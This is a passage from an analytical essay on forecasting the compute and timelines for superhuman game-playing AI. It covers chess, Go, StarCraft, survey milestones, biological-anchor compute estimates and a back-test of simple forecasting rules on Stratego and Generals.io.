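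General models can also use a lot of compute during a match. Suppose one uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before every move. At two FLOP per parameter, each move takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a match with 50 moves takes 10¹⁷. Training the specialist for the invented board game in the opening section took 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the general model would use in ten matches. For a few matches, a developer could save money by renting the general model, if it plays well enough. For an opponent that thousands of people will play every day, training the specialist would be much cheaper.

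## Forecasts of game-playing AI and how they turned out

People have been forecasting the strength of game programs since the 1960s. Most of these forecasts predict a date rather than the resources required, but they still matter for budgets because many of them assume how much a given increase in computing power improves play.

### Chess and the value of a deeper search

Programmers measure how far a chess program searches in plies, or single moves by one side. In 1982 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had versions of his champion program Belle play each other, with one searching a ply deeper than the other. According to Heinz's *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000), each extra ply was worth 246 Elo on average. A second experiment, which Thompson ran with Joe Condon in 1983, gave 217 Elo per ply.

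Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Thought, the best chess machine of 1990, used the same kind of relationship in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* to forecast the strength of its successor. They assumed that each extra ply of search adds 200 rating points. Each ply multiplies the number of positions by about six, or 2.6 doublings, so a doubling of speed is worth about 77 points. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and played at about 2,600. The planned machine would search a billion positions a second, which is 10.4 more doublings, or 800 points. They therefore forecast a rating of 3,400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record, and a win over him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

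Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, interpreted Thompson's results more cautiously, estimating a gain of only 40 points per doubling above a rating of 2,500. The table applies both rates to Deep Thought's rating of 2,600. The last column uses the speed of Deep Blue, the machine IBM eventually built, which searched roughly 200 million positions a second.

| Elo per doubling of speed | Rating at 1 billion positions a second | Rating at 200 million |
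| --- | --- | --- |
| 77 (Hsu and colleagues) | 3,400 | 3,220 |
| 40 (Robinson) | 3,020 | 2,920 |

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997 (*Chess and Informatics*). That score corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo, while a rating of 3,220 would have put Deep Blue about 320 ahead. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but Levy (1997) also judged Deep Blue to be one of the world's top four players, though not clearly the best. The lower rate fits this evidence much better. Hsu and colleagues were off by five years on the date and probably by about 300 points on the value of speed, even allowing for the machine being slower than planned.

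Thompson's matches had only 20 games each, too few to show which rate was right. For a scoring rate w over n games, Heinz calculates a 95% range of w ± 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n). A 15–5 result corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo, with a 95% range of about 40 to 480. With 1,000 games at the same scoring rate, the range would narrow to 167–217.

Heinz then played 17,150 games between versions of the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. As both searched further, the deeper version won less often and more games ended in draws. This was the first statistically solid evidence in computer chess that extra search brings diminishing returns. The forecast of 3,400 had extrapolated linearly from experiments that stopped at nine plies to a machine that would search 14 or 15.

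### Dates for a computer champion

Forecasters also extrapolated from the ratings of the best programs, without separating the effect of faster hardware from that of better programming. David Levy, an international master, did this in 1986 with ratings from 1967 to 1985, and his trend line reached world champion level in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, compares his forecast with answers from 43 computer scientists and strong players who attended a 1989 computer chess championship.

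| Forecast | Year | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levy's trend line, 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu's own guess, 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Median guess, 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Mean guess, 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's own guess, 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |

The mean leaves out people who answered "never". The trend line and the median expert were equally accurate, but individual experts' forecasts varied widely. Levy's personal guess was much less accurate than the projection from his graph.

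More experience didn't always make forecasts more accurate. In 1989, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, guessed that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 2000. By 1993 he had moved his forecast to between 2010 and 2020, because his program couldn't evaluate whether an isolated passed pawn was a strength or a weakness. The difficulty was real, but he was reasoning about what a program would have to understand to play like a champion, and Deep Blue won through extensive search despite its imperfect judgement.

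### Go before AlphaGo

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years, according to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016). Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong program Crazy Stone, had guessed about ten years. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy predicted world champion strength by around 2035, which was about 18 years too late. He had earlier predicted, correctly, that no program would beat a professional in a match by 1994.

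It is doubtful that experts as a group were so far off. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage says he knew of no rigorous poll on Go, and he gives counterexamples. Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on computer poker, told him in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off.

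Yamashita's success was partly luck. Progress slowed after 2011, and as Brundage points out, a forecaster who updated the trend line in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. Progress then sped up for reasons not reflected in the earlier ratings. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists several, including the adoption of deep neural networks from late 2014 and large corporate budgets from around 2016. The older ratings were also unreliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites the programmer David Fotland's warning that early programs seldom played in human tournaments.

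*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, and that progress was fairly smooth from year to year. AlphaGo departed from this pattern partly because DeepMind spent far more than anyone had before. Its team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. The smallest version tested used one GPU and 48 processors and was rated about 2,200, only slightly above the best older programs. The largest used 280 GPUs and 1,920 processors and was rated well over 3,000. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend in playing strength assume that effort and hardware will keep growing as they have, so their forecasts can fail if a rich company takes an interest in the game.

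Even after AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, informed people disagreed about who would win its match against Lee Sedol. Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the program that solved checkers, told Scientific American that he would bet on the human, though he thought AlphaGo could win within a year or two. Brundage plotted AlphaGo's Elo against its number of GPUs and extended the line from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes. He got roughly 3,500, which was Lee Sedol's level, and concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance. AlphaGo won 4–1. Using data on compute led Brundage to favor the right winner, but the result doesn't confirm the slope of his line, because DeepMind had also improved the program in the meantime.

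Brundage made similar forecasts for video games. In spring 2016 he extended the trend in median Atari scores and expected them to reach 190–250% of the human level by the end of the year. He later reported that two new DeepMind results fell near the bottom and top of that range. He also gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so that December, in test matches that DeepMind made public the following January. However, it had an easier view of the map than humans have. Brundage's forecasts for 2017 were less successful. He called them "a mixed bag" and said he now trusted his own short-term forecasts less.

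### Game milestones in surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts began to ask about games more systematically in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The table gives their median estimate of how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 50% chance of being feasible. Each researcher saw only a few of the milestones, so each median is based on a few dozen answers at most.

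| Milestone | Median forecast | Implied date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, given video of the screen | 6 years | 2022 | Disputed |
| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 8.8 years | 2025 | Met in 2020 on the standard 57 games |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years | 2034 | Open |

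"Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. The forecasts are hard to score because a milestone can be feasible without anyone attempting it.

Agent57 beat the Atari forecast by about five years, although it was tested on 57 Atari games rather than all of them. The StarCraft result depends on how strictly we read the question. AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of ranked players in 2019, three years before the median date, so the median was too pessimistic if AlphaStar counts. But AlphaStar received lists of units instead of video and didn't play a series against the best humans, so it didn't meet the question's exact wording, and by that standard the median was too optimistic.

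The Go question is the most useful for forecasting resource needs, because it limits practice as well as requiring strong play. The survey suggested that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero's smaller run needed 2.5 million games, 50 times as many, to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat him. AI Impacts repeated the question in its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Developers have had little reason to attempt the milestone, because practice games of Go are easy to generate and KataGo's savings came from reducing computation. Respondents expected this milestone much later than the other two, which suggests that they saw learning from little practice as a separate problem from playing well.

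### From Go games to human-level AI

Some forecasters have used game results to estimate when AI will match humans at everything. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, noted that chess machines reached champion level with about 3% of his estimate of the brain's processing power. He took this as support for the estimate, reasoning that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. But the chess result was a weak test, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and 0.3% or 30% could have seemed just as plausible.

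Carey built a more explicit projection on OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. He first considered the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, since a system that learned as efficiently as a child might need about that much. To allow for slower learning, he also set an AlphaGo Zero milestone, the compute needed to simulate a brain for the 285 years a person would take to play AlphaGo Zero's 2.5 million games at an hour each. This is about 16 times the compute needed for the 18-year simulation.

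Both figures depend on how much compute a brain simulation needs. Published estimates differ enormously.

| Brain estimate (FLOP per second) | 18 years (petaFLOP/s-days) | 285 years (petaFLOP/s-days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10¹³, the lowest | 200 | 3,100 |
| 10¹⁸, the median | 6.6 million | 100 million |
| 10²⁵, the highest | 7 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |

AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Using the median estimate, Carey calculated that the trend would pass the childhood milestone within 3.5 years and the AlphaGo Zero milestone 14 months later, around 2023. He warned that costs would stop the trend within 3.5 to 10 years.

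Compute grew more slowly than this. By the estimate given earlier, Grok 4 used 5.8 million petaFLOP/s-days in 2025, just short of the median childhood milestone and about 18 times short of the AlphaGo Zero milestone. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would take another two years to reach the AlphaGo Zero milestone. With the lowest brain estimate, GPT-3 had already passed that milestone in 2020, though it was far from human-level AI. The milestone is therefore too uncertain to use for predicting a date, even when we know exactly how much compute a system used.

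Carey listed several weaknesses himself. General intelligence might need more examples than Go does, but AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge, and the original AlphaGo needed about a tenth as many games because it learned from human ones. Simulating a brain may also be a very wasteful way to reproduce what it computes, which favors the lower estimates. But the milestone leaves out the experiments developers need to find a good design, whereas a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution.

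Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018), took a more pessimistic view of the trend. He argued that if recent progress had required a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each further increase should produce less progress than people had assumed. This follows only if people had judged the recent progress correctly, but it is a good reason to be careful when extrapolating from systems whose compute use is unknown.

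The choice of Go also matters. Hilton and colleagues compared how much humans and an ideally large network practice on two other games. The network needed around 10,000 times as many steps as a person on StarPilot and, by their rough estimate, 100 to 1,000 times as many on one-against-one Dota 2. Using the survey's guess for Lee Sedol, the factor for Go is about 50. The StarPilot comparison is unfair to the network because people bring their eyesight and general knowledge to the game, but it also isn't obvious that Go is the right model for learning everything else.

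### Cotra's effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020) tries to account for differences between tasks. She estimates the network size needed from the brain, and the number of data points from scaling laws. She then multiplies by an effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. The horizon length combines the effects of delayed rewards, rare rewards and noise.

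Cotra's measure is a multiplier, so doubling it doubles the practice needed, unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' similarly named effective horizon, which is an exponent.

She considers horizons from about one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years. With everything else fixed, this input can change the compute forecast by a factor of a billion. A network that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait years for it.

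Hilton and colleagues say that their experiment with handwritten digits supports and refines this approach. Part of the training didn't depend on the horizon, so multiplying all of it by the horizon overestimates the training needed until that part becomes negligible. The experiment also left out rare rewards and other noise, which Cotra's number includes. Such noise could change how compute scales with network size instead of just multiplying the compute needed.

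A second problem they raise is that their scaling-law exponents for the best network size ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8. A network 1,000 times larger than any tested would need 5,600 times as much compute at an exponent of 0.8, but 32 million times as much at 0.4. Biological anchors extrapolate a long way, so a modest error in the exponent can matter as much as the horizon.

Nobody can work out a game's effective horizon length from its rules, which is a practical problem for game developers. Dota 2 games have about 95 times as many steps as Go games, but OpenAI Five learned a great deal from rewards that came within seconds. A developer can measure the effective horizon by training an agent and counting how much practice it needs, but by then it is too late to use the measurement to predict that amount.

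### Ord's argument about long tasks

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning provides much less information per unit of compute than pretraining. A language model in pretraining gets a correction after every token, but in reinforcement learning on a long task it may produce thousands of tokens before learning only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates the reduction at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and it grows as tasks get longer.

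A result that comes out as a win with probability p carries

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

of information. This is 1 bit when p is one half, but only 0.08 when p is 1%. If a model writes 10,000 tokens for one pass-or-fail result, it gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. If pretraining gives 3 bits per token, that is 30,000 times as much.

The same limit applies to an agent that learns only from wins and losses. Ignoring draws, the result of a 211-move game of Go provides at most 0.005 bits per move, and the result of a 20,000-step Dota 2 game provides at most 0.00005 bits per step. If the compute needed depended mainly on this ratio, it would be extremely high for long games.

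Game-playing systems have gotten around the limit in two ways. Self-play keeps the win rate near one half, where each result carries the most information. Training can also use signals besides the final result. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the search at every move, and OpenAI Five was rewarded for gold and kills. Many language tasks offer no equivalent, so these successes don't refute Ord's argument about language models.

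A more serious objection is that bits are a poor measure of how much an agent learns. KataGo's ownership targets contain far more information than a win or loss, even though neighbouring points usually belong to the same player. Yet in Wu's tests, training without the ownership and score targets took only 1.65 times as long. The second Generals.io agent became superhuman with rewards only at the end of the game, and discarding many of its moves worked better in tests.

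The remaining argument is only that longer games take more compute to play, so each result takes more compute. This agrees with the most favourable theory, in which the number of games stays the same and the number of steps grows in proportion to game length.

### A back-test on Stratego and Generals.io

We can test some simple rules on two games for which the training compute is now known. The test is only illustrative, because it covers just two games, both successes, and we chose the rules after seeing the results. The figures to predict are 3,070 GPU-hours for Ataraxos in Stratego and 672 for the second Generals.io agent. We treat their H100 and H200 chips as equally fast.

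The first two rules start from Go or Dota 2. For Go, we use the 7 × 10²¹ FLOP that AlphaGo Zero's smaller run needed to surpass the program that beat Lee Sedol. For Dota 2, we use Rerun's total of about 200 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 at 30% of its rated speed does about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so these amounts equal 6,500 GPU-hours for Go and 16,000 for Dota 2.

To scale a forecast with game length, we multiply it by the ratio of the two games' steps per game. Stratego has about 380 steps per game, compared with 211 for Go and 20,000 for Dota 2. The forecast for Stratego is therefore 6,500 × 380/211 ≈ 11,700 GPU-hours when scaled from Go, and 16,000 × 380/20,000 ≈ 300 GPU-hours when scaled from Dota 2. For Generals.io, we use 1,000 steps, the number of moves in a long game.

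We scale with the number of actions in the same way. Stratego has about 20 legal moves per turn and Go has 250. For Dota 2 we use 25,000, which is near the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. In Generals.io, a player can send all or half of an army from any of up to 529 cells in four directions, which makes up to 4,232 possible actions. Most are illegal at any given moment, so we compare this total with the 361 points of a Go board and the 1.84 million combinations in Dota 2.

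Under the third rule, we divide the cost of the last comparable system by a yearly rate of improvement, compounded over the years since that system. For Stratego we start from DeepNash, which came 3.4 years before Ataraxos and had a midpoint cost of $3.75 million. We use rates of improvement from Go, because using the later fall in Stratego costs would be circular. These rates were 8× a year from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero and 4× to 26× for KataGo, and all were available by 2022. At 4× a year, the cost falls by a factor of 4^3.4 = 111, to $34,000, or 13,000 GPU-hours at $2.60 each. For Generals.io we start from Ataraxos and assume a gap of nine months.

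| Rule | Stratego forecast (GPU-hours) | Miss | Generals.io forecast (GPU-hours) | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length, from Go | 11,700 | 3.8× too high | 30,700 | 46× too high |
| Length, from Dota 2 | 300 | 10× too low | 800 | 1.2× too high |
| Actions, from Go | 520 | 6× too low | 76,000 | 113× too high |
| Actions, from Dota 2 | 13 | 240× too low | 37 | 18× too low |
| Last system, 4× a year | 13,000 | 4.2× too high | 1,090 | 1.6× too high |
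| Last system, 8× a year | 1,200 | 2.5× too low | 650 | Under 5% too low |
| Last system, 26× a year | 22 | 138× too low | 270 | 2.5× too low |

Forecasts based on the number of actions are the least accurate. Forecasts based on game length are better, and the one that starts from Dota 2 comes very close for Generals.io, but this is probably a coincidence. Starting from Go instead gives an estimate 38 times higher, and the rule includes no way to choose the starting game. Game length is also uncertain. Ataraxos's practice games averaged about 1,280 steps, more than three times the figure we used.

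Forecasts based on the last comparable system have the smallest errors at moderate assumed rates of improvement. The Generals.io result makes this rule look more accurate than it is, though, because the developers borrowed methods from Ataraxos. The forecast also depends heavily on which system counts as comparable. A forecast based on the first Generals.io agent's 36 GPU-hours would have been almost 19 times too low, even assuming no yearly fall in the compute needed, because that agent was far from superhuman.

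The Stratego forecast depends most on the choice of rate. Using 26× a year instead of 4× changes it by a factor of almost 600 over 3.4 years. Over longer gaps, the rule fails. A forecaster who took the length-based estimate from Go and applied a fourfold yearly fall from October 2017 to July 2025 would have predicted that superhuman Stratego needed about 15 minutes on one GPU.
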